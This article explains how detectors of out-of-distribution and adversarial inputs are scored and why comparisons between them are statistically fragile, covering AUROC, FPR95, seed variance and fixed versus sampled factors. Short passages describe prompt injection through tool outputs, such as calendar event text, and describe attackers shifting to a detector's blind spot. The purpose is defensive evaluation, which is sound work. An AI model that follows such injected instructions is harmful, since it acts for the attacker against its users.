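# Statistical reliability of comparisons between adversarial and out-of-distribution detectors

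## Detectors and how their performance is scored

A machine-learning classifier assigns a class to every input it receives. A network trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle will also put a photograph of a house number into one of those ten classes, sometimes with near-total confidence. A detector is a rule that runs alongside the classifier, scores each input and flags it if the score crosses a threshold, so that the system can withhold a prediction or pass the case to a person.

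Detectors flag two kinds of input, out-of-distribution and adversarial. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that supplied the model's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another one. An adversarial input is one that somebody built or altered on purpose to make a model err or misbehave. Researchers have published hundreds of papers on OOD detection alone, and a paper on a new detector usually supports it with a table of scores in which it leads the older ones, sometimes by several points and sometimes by a fraction of one. How strongly such a lead favors the new detector depends on how much the scores would change if someone repeated the experiment.

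### The detection task

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compares two scores on a pair of images. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, gave a CIFAR-10 image a confidence of 1.0 and a house number from another collection, SVHN, a confidence of 0.99. A detector that relied on confidence would need a threshold between those two values to tell the images apart. Negative energy, another score computed from the same network, was 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 image and 7.11 for the SVHN image, which leaves far more room for a threshold.

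Researchers partly decide what counts as OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts an image of a car as OOD for a classifier of animals. It does not count a blurred image of a dog as OOD, because the image still shows a dog, so a detector should accept it.

For language models, the inputs are text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) studied agents, which are language models that call tools such as a calendar or a bank account and act on the results. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that a tool returns, such as the description of a calendar event, and the agent may follow them. A detector screens each tool output before the agent sees it, but it can miss an attack or flag harmless text. PIGuard, a popular detector, gave the confirmation "Password updated." its maximum score of 1.00, so a system that drops flagged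 outputs would fail an innocent task. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, pose the same detection problem.

### Kinds of detector

The simplest detectors use only the classifier's outputs. A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1,\dots,f_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the largest of these probabilities as the score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) used the largest logit instead in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. The energy detector uses $\log\sum_k e^{f_k}$, a smooth version of the maximum logit.

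The maximum softmax probability omits information that the maximum logit and the energy score keep, because softmax ignores any constant added to every logit. For example, logits of (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4) give exactly the same softmax probabilities, with a maximum of 0.9995, but the maximum logits are 10 and 5, and the energy scores also differ by 5. If unfamiliar inputs tend to produce lower logits for every class, the softmax score loses the evidence in that shared drop. It can also be low for an ordinary image when there are many similar classes, because the probability can spread over several of them.

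Other detectors use the classifier's features, the numbers that the network computes for an input before the final layer. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, then scores an input with features $z$ by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, $\min_c (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$. This is ordinary squared distance after rescaling each direction by how much the training data vary along it. The method works best if each class forms a roughly Gaussian cloud. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun et al., 2022) drops that assumption and measures the distance from the input to its k-th nearest training example, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10.

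A post-hoc detector is one that needs only a trained network. Researchers can therefore compare twenty such detectors on the same network and the same images.

The remaining detectors need training of their own. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) trains the classifier for some further passes over its data while also showing it a large set of unrelated images. The loss function pushes the classifier's predictions on those images towards equal probability for every class. Most prompt detectors also need their own training. Liu's fifteen were separate classifiers with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Some detectors are mixed cases. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) evaluated jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals, and one of them was a small linear classifier fitted to those signals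 on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts.

### AUROC

The most common single measure of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the detection threshold varies. The area is the probability that the detector ranks a random abnormal input as more abnormal than a random normal one.

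Suppose high scores mean "looks normal", three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three OOD inputs score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs of one ID and one OOD input. The ID inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 each beat all three OOD inputs, which gives six correct pairs. The one at 0.6 beats 0.4 and 0.2 but loses to 0.7. Eight pairs of nine are in order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. With $m$ ID scores $s_i$ and $n$ OOD scores $t_j$ the general formula is

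$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i>t_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_i=t_j]\Big),$$

where the second term gives half credit for ties. A perfect detector gets 1 and a coin toss 0.5. Papers usually print it as a percentage, and a "point" below means one percentage point, or 0.01 of AUROC.

Real tests involve many more pairs. The ImageNet-1K test in OpenOOD v1.5 has 45,000 ID images, and one of its OOD sets has 5,879, which makes about 265 million pairs. These pairs are not independent, because each image appears in thousands of them.

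Gaps between detectors vary widely in size. When Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues trained a network on Places365, a large scene dataset, the maximum logit averaged an AUROC of 85.8% and the maximum softmax probability 76.0%, a gap of 9.8 points. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 90.22% and 90.08%, a gap of 0.14 points. Very little noise might be enough to produce the smaller gap, whereas the larger one would take a great deal.

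### FPR95 and the question of which class is positive

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With 100 ID inputs, the threshold is just above the fifth-lowest ID score. If 58 of 200 OOD inputs score above that threshold, FPR95 is 29%. Lower is better, and a detector that does no better than chance gets about 95%.

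FPR95 and AUROC can rank detectors differently, even when computed from the same scores. Liu, Owens and colleagues compared the energy and softmax scores on one CIFAR-10 network, with texture images as the OOD set. Energy had the better FPR95 (52.79% against 59.28%) but the worse AUROC (85.22% against 88.50%).

The meaning of "false positive" depends on which class is counted as positive, and Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that OOD papers disagree on this. The papers on energy, nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance count ID inputs as positive, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). The Outlier Exposure paper, OpenOOD v1.5 and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) count abnormal inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of normal inputs flagged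 when the detector catches 95% of abnormal ones. Papers on malicious prompts also count the abnormal class as positive, but they commonly fix the false positive rate and report the share of malicious prompts detected.

| Positive class | Where the threshold goes | Number reported |
|---|---|---|
| ID inputs | accepts 95% of ID inputs | share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted |
| OOD inputs | flags 95% of OOD inputs | share of ID inputs wrongly flagged |
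| Malicious prompts | flags 1% of benign prompts | share of attacks caught |

Swapping the positive and negative classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out, but it can change FPR95 substantially. One detector simulated by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues has an AUROC of 84.68%, and its FPR95 is 46% when the threshold is set on OOD inputs and 80% when it is set on ID inputs. From here on, FPR95 has the meaning given in the first row of the table.

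Papers on prompt attacks tend to score detectors at a fixed, low false-alarm rate because benign prompts vastly outnumber attacks. At a million benign prompts a day, a 5% rate means 50,000 false alarms. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports the share of attacks caught at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. A high AUROC does not guarantee that a detector will catch many attacks at such low rates. Tehabsim and colleagues found jailbreak detectors that had a high AUROC on some kinds of attack but caught few of those attacks at the chosen threshold.

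### Training runs, seeds and a little statistics

A training run is one complete training of a network or detector. Training starts from random weights and presents the data in random order, so two runs of the same code produce different networks, and a post-hoc detector will score differently on each. The seed is the number that starts the random generator and so determines the starting weights and the data order. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but it also limits the conclusion to that seed, as *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2022) notes.

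Papers differ in what a seed controls, so it is worth checking. In Kirchheim and colleagues' experiments, the seed determined the data split, the initial weights and the data order. For one jailbreak detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, a single seed set the detector's reference prompts, the sample of attacks and a randomised component of the scoring, so changing the seed changed both the detector and the test.

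To illustrate the statistical terms, suppose five training runs of a detector give AUROCs of 89.2, 89.6, 90.0, 90.4 and 90.8%, with a mean of 90.0%.

The **standard deviation** measures how far single runs typically lie from the mean. The squares of the five deviations add up to 1.60. Dividing by four, one less than the number of runs, gives 0.40, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.63 points.

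The **standard error** measures how far the mean would typically move if someone repeated the whole five-run experiment. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.63/√5 = 0.28 points. More runs shrink the standard error but not the standard deviation, which they only help estimate more precisely.

A 95% **confidence interval** is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true long-run mean in 95% of repeated experiments. For five results from a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean, which here gives 89.2% to 90.8%.

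A **p-value** is the probability of getting a result at least as far from an assumed value as the one observed, if the assumed value were true. If this detector's long-run mean were 89.0%, the mean of five runs would differ from it by at least the observed one point, relative to the runs' spread, about 2.4% of the time, so p = 0.024. People often misread this as a 2.4% probability that the long-run mean is 89.0%.

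### A typical results table

Rows are methods, columns are datasets, and each cell holds a mean and usually a ± value. This excerpt from OpenOOD v1.5 gives AUROC in percent for the detectors described above on "near-OOD" datasets, which resemble the training data.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 83.34 ± 0.06 | 76.02 |
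| Maximum logit | 87.52 ± 0.47 | 82.90 ± 0.04 | 76.46 |
| Energy | 87.58 ± 0.46 | 82.50 ± 0.05 | 75.89 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 ± 0.20 | 81.57 ± 0.17 | 71.10 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20 ± 2.40 | 61.93 ± 0.51 | 55.44 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.82 ± 0.21 | 84.84 ± 0.16 | not run |

Each column heading names only the ID dataset, and each cell is an average over two OOD datasets paired with it. For CIFAR-10, these are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

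The ± in such a table can be a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval. The five invented runs above would appear as 90.0 ± 0.6, ± 0.3 or ± 0.8, respectively. Zhang and colleagues state that theirs is a standard deviation. If the ± is undefined, a small value may reflect a stable detector or only the choice of formula.

Zhang and colleagues used three runs for the first two columns, and *ICONIC-444* (2026), a more recent benchmark, also averages over three seeds. The ImageNet-1K column has no ± because the post-hoc detectors there ran on a single ready-made network. Readers therefore can't judge stability from a missing ±. The ± can also be missing when there were several runs, as in the main Outlier Exposure results, which are averages of ten runs printed without any spread.

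It is hard to tell from the table whether a gap between two detectors would recur. Maximum softmax probability leads energy by 0.45 points on CIFAR-10, and both detectors ran on the same three networks. The printed means and standard deviations are consistent with energy losing on all three networks, and equally consistent with it winning on one. Only the run-by-run differences would distinguish these cases, and the table does not include them. Kirchheim and colleagues repeatedly drew five results per method from a large pool of experiments and found that three different detectors each had a substantial chance of finishing first.

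## What it means to say one detector is better than another

A results table shows that detector A scored higher than detector B on particular networks and test inputs. Calling A the better detector usually implies that it would also score higher on other networks or inputs, and the evidence needed depends on how many of these the claim covers. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) separates questions about one fixed classifier from questions about the learning algorithm that produced it. Comparisons of post-hoc detectors need the same distinction, because retraining changes the network the detector is applied to.

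### Five claims

"A beats B" can be any of five claims, which differ in what a researcher would have to repeat in order to check them.

1. A beats B on this trained network. The network stays the same and the researcher draws fresh test inputs.
2. A beats B on average over retraining with the same recipe. The researcher trains new networks from new seeds and scores both detectors on each.
3. A beats B on average over a population of datasets. The researcher draws new dataset pairs, which can mean training on new ID data as well as testing on new OOD data.
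4. A beats B across architectures and training recipes. The researcher varies the network's design, its data augmentation, its loss function and its training schedule.
5. A beats B against an attacker who responds to the detector. This claim concerns the worst input that the attacker can find, so no average estimates it.

One trained model can be better than another even when the methods that produced them are equally good. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, trained one network design 100,000 times on each of seven text-labeling tasks. They split the models at random into two groups and compared models across the groups with a significance test at the 0.05 level. Both groups came from identical code, so a test of the code should have found a difference in about 5% of pairs. It found one in 11% to 34% of them, depending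 on the task. The test worked properly. Many of the paired models did differ, but only because one had a luckier random seed.

The fourth claim needs more attention than it gets. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 networks that had the same architecture and training set but different training recipes. The particular pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variance in AUROC. Training networks with a single recipe and different random seeds would not have revealed this.

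The fifth claim can favor a different detector than the others do. Suppose attackers use 100 styles of malicious prompt equally often. Detector A catches every prompt in 99 styles and none in the last, while detector B catches 95% in every style. On average, A leads by 99% to 95%. Once attackers notice the style that A misses and switch to it, A catches nothing and B still catches 95%. Testing more prompts from the original mix would only make the 99% estimate more precise. Evidence for the fifth claim requires a search for attacks aimed at each detector. Even then, the result is only an upper bound on the detector's catch rate against the worst attack, because a better attacker might find something worse.

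### The variance of an average lead

For the claims about averages, the arithmetic is fairly simple. Let $d_{rk}$ be A's AUROC minus B's on training run $r$ and dataset pair $k$, with both detectors scoring the same network and the same inputs. Write it as

$$d_{rk} = \Delta + b_k + a_r + c_{rk} + e_k .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the overall difference that the claim is about. The dataset effect $b_k$ is the extra lead that A gets on dataset $k$, and the run effect $a_r$ is the extra lead it gets on network $r$. The interaction $c_{rk}$ covers combinations, such as a network that favors A on textures but not on house numbers. The test-sampling error $e_k$ arises because the test set is finite. It has no subscript $r$ because every run faces the same test inputs. (Any part of that error that does change from run to run goes into $c_{rk}$.)

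Now average over $R$ runs and $K$ datasets:

$$\bar d = \Delta + \frac1K\sum_k b_k + \frac1R\sum_r a_r + \frac1{RK}\sum_{r,k} c_{rk} + \frac1K\sum_k e_k .$$

Each $b_k$ appears in $R$ of the $RK$ differences, so its weight is $R/(RK) = 1/K$. If the effects are independent with mean zero, their variances add, and the mean of $n$ of them has $1/n$ of the variance of one. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{RK} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{K}.$$

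$R$ is missing from the first and last terms. Another training run adds neither a new dataset nor a new test image.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, used a formula of this kind for game-playing agents, with maps in place of datasets. In that setting, evaluation noise shrinks as the number of runs grows, because each agent's evaluation counts as a fresh random draw. Reruns of a detector benchmark don't provide such fresh draws, because they use the same images. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) measured how much evaluation noise reruns can remove in a simulated regression problem, with 20 training runs on one fixed split of the data. Averaging over reruns can reduce only the randomness specific to a single fit, which made up 55% of the evaluation noise for a small neural network and none of it for ridge regression, which gives the same answer every time.

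The formula assumes that each run uses one network for all $K$ datasets, as when a CIFAR-10 classifier is tested on several OOD sets. If every dataset pair has its own ID data, then run 2 on CIFAR-10 and run 2 on ImageNet-1K use unrelated networks, and the run effects average out over all $RK$ networks. When OOD sets share an ID test set, they also share part of their test-sampling error, so the last term falls more slowly than $1/K$.

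### Three datasets and nine runs

Suppose the standard deviations are 1.5 points for the dataset effect, 0.6 for the run effect, 0.6 for the interaction and 0.3 for test sampling. (These values are invented.) With three datasets and three runs, the variance is

$$\frac{2.25}{3}+\frac{0.36}{3}+\frac{0.36}{9}+\frac{0.09}{3} = 0.75+0.12+0.04+0.03 = 0.94,$$

which gives a standard error of 0.97 points. Tripling the runs to nine gives 0.75 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.83, and a standard error of 0.91. Six more training runs have narrowed the uncertainty by 0.06 points. Infinitely many would bring it only to 0.88. Nine datasets with the original three runs would bring it to 0.63, and if the new datasets are OOD sets for the same classifier, they need no further training at all.

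*Analysis of variance* (Gelman, 2005) describes the corresponding mistake in a factory. An engineer tries each of four treatments on five machines and measures each machine six times. That makes 30 measurements per treatment, but if machines differ, the standard error should be calculated from the five machine averages, because repeated measurements don't increase the number of machines.

The problem is worse in practice than in the example, because the dataset standard deviation is unknown. Even if three dataset effects were observed without error and came from a normal distribution, an estimate of 1.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 9.4. Gelman's *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"* (2005) notes that a variance across new groups is inherently difficult to estimate from only five groups. Detector papers often use fewer than five datasets.

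### Fixed and sampled factors

The dataset term belongs in the sum only if the claim extends to other datasets. A factor is fixed if the claim concerns only the levels in the experiment, and sampled if it extends to other levels of the same kind. Gelman describes this as the choice between inference about existing levels and inference about new ones. If the claim is only about these three datasets, the average of their $b_k$ is part of what the researcher wants to estimate, so it doesn't count as error.

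The same invented experiment then has several standard errors, in points:

| The claim concerns | Terms that count as error | 3 runs | 9 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| these test inputs | run, interaction | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| these three datasets | run, interaction, test sampling | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| new datasets of the same kind | all four | 0.97 | 0.91 |

If detector A has an observed lead of one point after nine runs, that lead is 3.5 standard errors from zero when the claim is about these datasets, and 1.1 standard errors from zero when the claim is about new datasets.

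The choice of what to treat as fixed and what to treat as sampled can change a published conclusion. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of reducing gender bias in the language model BERT, using 25 pretrained models for each method and a test built on 60 occupations. The p-value was 0.005 when the analysis treated the occupations as fixed and the models as sampled, 0.053 when it treated the models as fixed and the occupations as sampled, and 0.132 when it treated both as sampled.

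For OOD detection, Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, showed that resampling the images in a shared test set gives information about new images from the same source, but not about other sources. Conclusions about other sources require several benchmarks or an explicit model of how benchmarks arise. For example, in their own comparison of two training methods, with two runs each, one method led by 0.56 points in average AUROC over five OOD sets. It led by 2.8 points on SVHN and trailed by 1.2 on LSUN-R, a set of scene photographs. Without SVHN, its average lead on the other four sets was 0.02 points.

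These datasets were not drawn at random, so treating them as a sample from a population is a modeling choice. *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"* notes that analysts of US state data often treat the 50 states as part of a larger hypothetical population, though no other states exist, because they want to find a general law. A paper that recommends a detector for data nobody has collected yet makes a similar generalization. The independence assumption is probably too strong here, since researchers tend to reuse similar image collections, and three similar datasets carry less information than three independent draws.

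### The usual inference, premise by premise

Most papers argue that detector A is better than detector B because A's mean score over three seeds is higher on the benchmarks tested. This argument needs at least six premises when stated in full.

1. A's mean over three runs was higher on the benchmark's test inputs. This is the observation, and barring errors in the code it is secure.
2. A would also lead on fresh inputs from the same datasets. Test-sampling variation threatens this premise, mainly when a test set is small or the lead is tiny.
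3. A would also lead on average over many more runs. Run variation threatens it, and so does the interaction, since three runs may happen to suit A on these datasets.
4. The benchmark datasets represent the data on which people will use A. Dataset variation threatens it, and no number of seeds helps.
5. A's lead does not depend on the architecture and recipe in the experiment. Variation between recipes threatens it.
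6. The inputs will not change in response to the detector. For OOD images this is usually reasonable. For malicious prompts it is usually false.

Saying one detector is better also assumes a choice of score, since FPR95 and AUROC can rank the same detectors differently, but that choice is about what to measure.

Researchers can rely on the third premise for a long time without noticing. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that compared training recipes for a language model on the assumption that running a recipe twice would give the same score. When the researchers later changed only the seed, they found that training variation was roughly twice as large as the ±3.4 points of sampling error that a 1,000-item test implies.

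A ± computed over seeds is relevant only to premise 3, so it can be very small in a paper that has almost no evidence for premise 4.

### The practitioner with one network

A practitioner might object that retraining is irrelevant, because a company deploys one network with fixed weights and needs to know which detector works best on that network. Dietterich's example is a firm that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells. The firm wants the most accurate classifier it can find and has no interest in how the algorithm would perform on another run.

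The objection is right for that firm, which should make the first claim and test the candidates on its own network with as many relevant inputs as it can collect. A paper on a new detector is different because readers will apply the method to networks that the paper didn't test, and its results help them only if they carry over. Dietterich's other example, an email program that keeps relearning its junk filter from each user's messages, is closer to these readers' case because the program's maker has to choose a learning algorithm. Companies that retrain their classifiers every few months also need a detector that works on the next network.

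The objection does give a reason for caution about averages. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) notes that an average effect is sure to match the effect for a particular unit only if the effect is the same for every unit. If A's long-run lead on the practitioner's own dataset is one point, then under the same invented figures its lead on any single network has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.36+0.36} = 0.85$ points. If that lead is roughly normal, B is the better detector on about 12% of networks. The run variance therefore matters to the practitioner too, because it helps show how far to trust a published average without a local test.

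### Detectors built on one pretrained model

Many detectors of malicious prompts start from a large pretrained language model and add either a probe (a small classifier fitted to the model's internal signals) or a set of reference prompts. Repeated runs draw new starting weights for the probe, new training examples or a new reference set, but they all use the same pretrained model. That model is therefore a fixed factor, whether or not the paper mentions it.

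Sometimes a new seed changes even less. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reran one model with three seeds and found standard deviations below 0.5 points. The weights were the same each time and the model always chose its most probable output, so little could vary between runs. The benchmark's documentation warns against using this spread to judge whether two models differ.

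Refitting on a single pretrained model can miss a large part of the variation between runs. Sellam and colleagues froze each of their 25 BERT models and trained five small classifiers on top of it to work out which person a pronoun refers to. The correlation between the system's gender bias and real employment statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. Refitting the classifier many times on one BERT model would have missed much of that range. Knopov and Shvai analyzed a related set of 125 models, made by fine-tuning each of 25 pretrained models five times. They attributed 38% of the variance in accuracy to the pretraining seed on two tasks and 13% on a third. When the share is 38%, averaging accuracy over endless refits of one pretrained model would still leave 62% of the standard deviation of a single run.

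These figures are for individual scores. A paired difference between two detectors should be more reliable when a quirk of the pretrained model affects both in the same way. In the BERT experiments, further training on sentences with swapped pronouns lowered the bias for most of the 25 seeds, even though their initial levels of bias differed widely.

Holding the pretraining fixed is legitimate if the claim is about one released model that many people use with identical weights. A claim that probes beat separate text classifiers in general needs more than one pretrained model. Few groups can afford to pretrain a large model even twice, so a practical substitute is to repeat the comparison on several released models. These models differ in architecture and training data as well as in seed, so the result is evidence for the fourth claim but does not isolate the effect of the pretraining seed.

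## How much detector performance varies between training runs

Two runs of the same training code can produce classifiers with almost equal accuracy but detectors of very different quality. In an early demonstration, *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained a ResNet, a standard image network, ten times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 92.73%, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points. With SVHN house numbers as the OOD set, the nearest-neighbor detector had a mean AUROC of 76.84% with a standard deviation of 14.89 points, and its best and worst networks were 50 points apart. Because AUROC cannot exceed 100%, the detector did worse than chance on at least one network. The maximum softmax probability, computed from the same ten networks, had a mean AUROC of 85.77% with a standard deviation of 1.09 points.

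Szyc and colleagues compared seven detectors. The nearest-neighbor detector ranked first on at least one network and last on at least one other, so a paper based on a single training run could have reported either result.

### Ten seeds and seven detectors

They ran the same experiment on two more networks. They trained MobileNet, a smaller image network, ten times on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and fine-tuned BERT eight times to sort news articles into world, sports and business. BERT's accuracy was 97.49 ± 0.11%, and its OOD set was science and technology articles. The table gives the mean AUROC and its standard deviation over seeds for six of the detectors. The local outlier factor, in the last two rows, compares the density of training data around an input with the density around its neighbors.

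| Detector | ResNet, SVHN as OOD | ResNet, CIFAR-100 as OOD | MobileNet, SVHN as OOD | BERT, science news as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 85.77 ± 1.09 | 85.87 ± 0.42 | 78.11 ± 4.21 | 71.06 ± 11.79 |
| Energy | 84.27 ± 1.52 | 87.77 ± 0.42 | 82.92 ± 4.75 | 72.54 ± 7.54 |
| Nearest neighbors | 76.84 ± 14.89 | 64.27 ± 7.68 | 65.20 ± 7.63 | 79.21 ± 5.21 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 78.30 ± 6.29 | 63.94 ± 6.84 | 70.52 ± 7.08 | 78.09 ± 2.57 |
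| Local outlier factor, cosine | 70.80 ± 6.30 | 57.76 ± 3.38 | 82.72 ± 3.47 | 78.14 ± 3.27 |
| Local outlier factor, Euclidean | 82.96 ± 7.03 | 60.15 ± 3.82 | 76.23 ± 3.88 | 77.79 ± 3.22 |

Published gaps between leading detectors are often smaller than most of these standard deviations. But a large spread doesn't always change the ranking. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the three detectors that use only the ResNet's outputs were the top three, in the same order, on all ten networks.

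### Is the spread only noise from the test set?

Szyc and colleagues also measured how the choice of OOD images affects detector performance. They kept each network fixed and drew 100 random samples of 10,000 OOD images from the 50,000 or 72,000 available. Across four dataset pairs and seven detectors, the standard deviation of AUROC ranged from 0.11 to 0.27 points. Only nearest neighbors and Mahalanobis distance changed places in the AUROC ranking, and only on one dataset pair, where their mean scores were 0.04 points apart.

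These redraws slightly understate test-sampling variation, because the ID images stayed the same and the draws overlapped. But even if both sets were completely redrawn, with $n$ ID and $n$ OOD images and an AUROC of $A$, the standard deviation of the AUROC would be at most $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$. For an AUROC of 86% and 10,000 images of each kind, that is 0.35 points.

A finite test set also contributes to the spread between runs. If two networks have the same long-run accuracy but make mistakes on different images, one will score higher on a particular test set because that set happens to contain more of the images it gets right. This chance effect on a network's score is specific to the combination of network and test set. Redrawing the test set would also vary it, so its standard deviation can't be larger than that of test sampling as a whole, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for an accuracy $p$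 on $n$ images.

The observed spread in accuracy was 0.27 points for the ten ResNets, against a limit of 0.26, and 0.31 points for the MobileNets, against a limit of 0.43. So there is little sign here that any seed produced a truly better classifier. Keller Jordan argued in 2023 that much of the spread in ordinary test accuracy is finite-sample noise of this kind.

For AUROC on SVHN, the steadiest detector on the ResNets was maximum softmax probability, and even its standard deviation was three times the 0.35-point ceiling. The standard deviation for nearest neighbors was about 35 times that detector's own ceiling. The ten networks differ in how they treat house numbers, and a larger test set would not have removed the difference. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the output-based detectors had a standard deviation of 0.42, and chance could account for much of that.

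### Why detection can vary when accuracy does not

Szyc and colleagues argue that detector performance varies because training fixes the boundaries between classes but leaves the arrangement of features within and around each class largely free. Retraining gives similar boundaries, and therefore similar accuracy, but it changes the arrangement of features, which affects detectors that measure distances between them.

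A little algebra shows how much freedom there is. The last layer computes the logits as $f = Wz + b$ from the features $z$. With ten classes, $W$ has ten rows, so at most ten directions in feature space affect the logits. The ResNets in the experiment had about 2,000 features. Write $z = u + v$, where $u$ lies in the directions that $W$ uses and $v$ is perpendicular to all of them. Then $Wv = 0$, and the logits depend on $u$ alone. The distance between two inputs depends on both parts:

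$$\lVert z - z'\rVert^2 = \lVert u-u'\rVert^2 + \lVert v-v'\rVert^2 .$$

Training affects $v$ indirectly, through the earlier layers, but the classification loss on an image doesn't depend on $v$. Two networks could therefore have identical logits but differ in which training images are closest to a new one.

Limited data add to the problem, because the Mahalanobis detector has to estimate the covariance of features within classes. A covariance matrix in 2,000 dimensions has about two million distinct entries, and Szyc and colleagues had 5,000 training images per class.

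One comparison in OpenOOD v1.5 fits this account well. Zhang and colleagues scored the same three CIFAR-10 networks with the Mahalanobis distance and with a relative version, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. The subtracted distance nearly equals the original in directions that don't separate the classes, so those directions largely cancel. With the relative version, the standard deviation across the networks fell from 2.40 to 0.28 points on near-OOD data and from 1.36 to 0.21 on far-OOD data, the group of OOD sets that look least like the training images. Three networks are too few to estimate the size of the reduction precisely, but it is large in both groups.

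This explanation is incomplete because the loss doesn't fully determine the outputs either. It constrains the logits only on training images, so the logits for an OOD image, such as a house number, depend on how the network happens to generalize. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) plotted the loss around three networks trained from different seeds. All three lay in regions of low loss for ID data, but their losses for OOD data were very different.

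### Output-based detectors are not always steadier

Feature geometry cannot be the only thing that varies between training runs, because detectors that use the outputs would then always vary less. In the BERT column of the table, maximum softmax probability, which uses the outputs, had the largest standard deviation of the seven detectors, and Mahalanobis distance, which uses the features, had the smallest. Szyc and colleagues say their conclusions for text are the same as for images. The spreads are large in both, but on images Mahalanobis distance varied more than maximum softmax probability.

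Fang and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s, a smaller ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and published every network's score. The lowest and highest AUROC for four detectors were as follows. (iSUN is a set of scene images.)

| Detector | SVHN | iSUN | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 83.3–89.7 | 88.7–93.0 | 87.3–89.9 |
| Energy | 79.2–89.0 | 91.2–95.5 | 85.9–90.4 |
| Nearest neighbors | 89.4–94.4 | 92.2–95.1 | 92.2–93.4 |
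| Mahalanobis distance | 88.2–97.5 | 44.9–98.6 | 57.9–94.0 |

Nearest neighbors varied the most of any detector on Szyc and colleagues' ResNets, but it varies the least here. Its standard deviation on SVHN is 1.8 points, compared with 2.5 for maximum softmax probability and 3.5 for energy. Mahalanobis distance is as unstable as the theory suggests. On iSUN, its AUROC was between 88.9% and 98.6% for eight of the ten networks, 75.5% for another and 44.9% for the last. The standard deviation is 17 points, slightly more than the 14.89 that stood out in the earlier study.

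The category "feature-based" is too broad to predict a detector's stability. Fang and colleagues' version of the Mahalanobis detector combined several layers using a small regression fitted to clean and adversarial images, which gave it more parts that could change between runs. Their nearest-neighbor detector only looked up distances in one layer.

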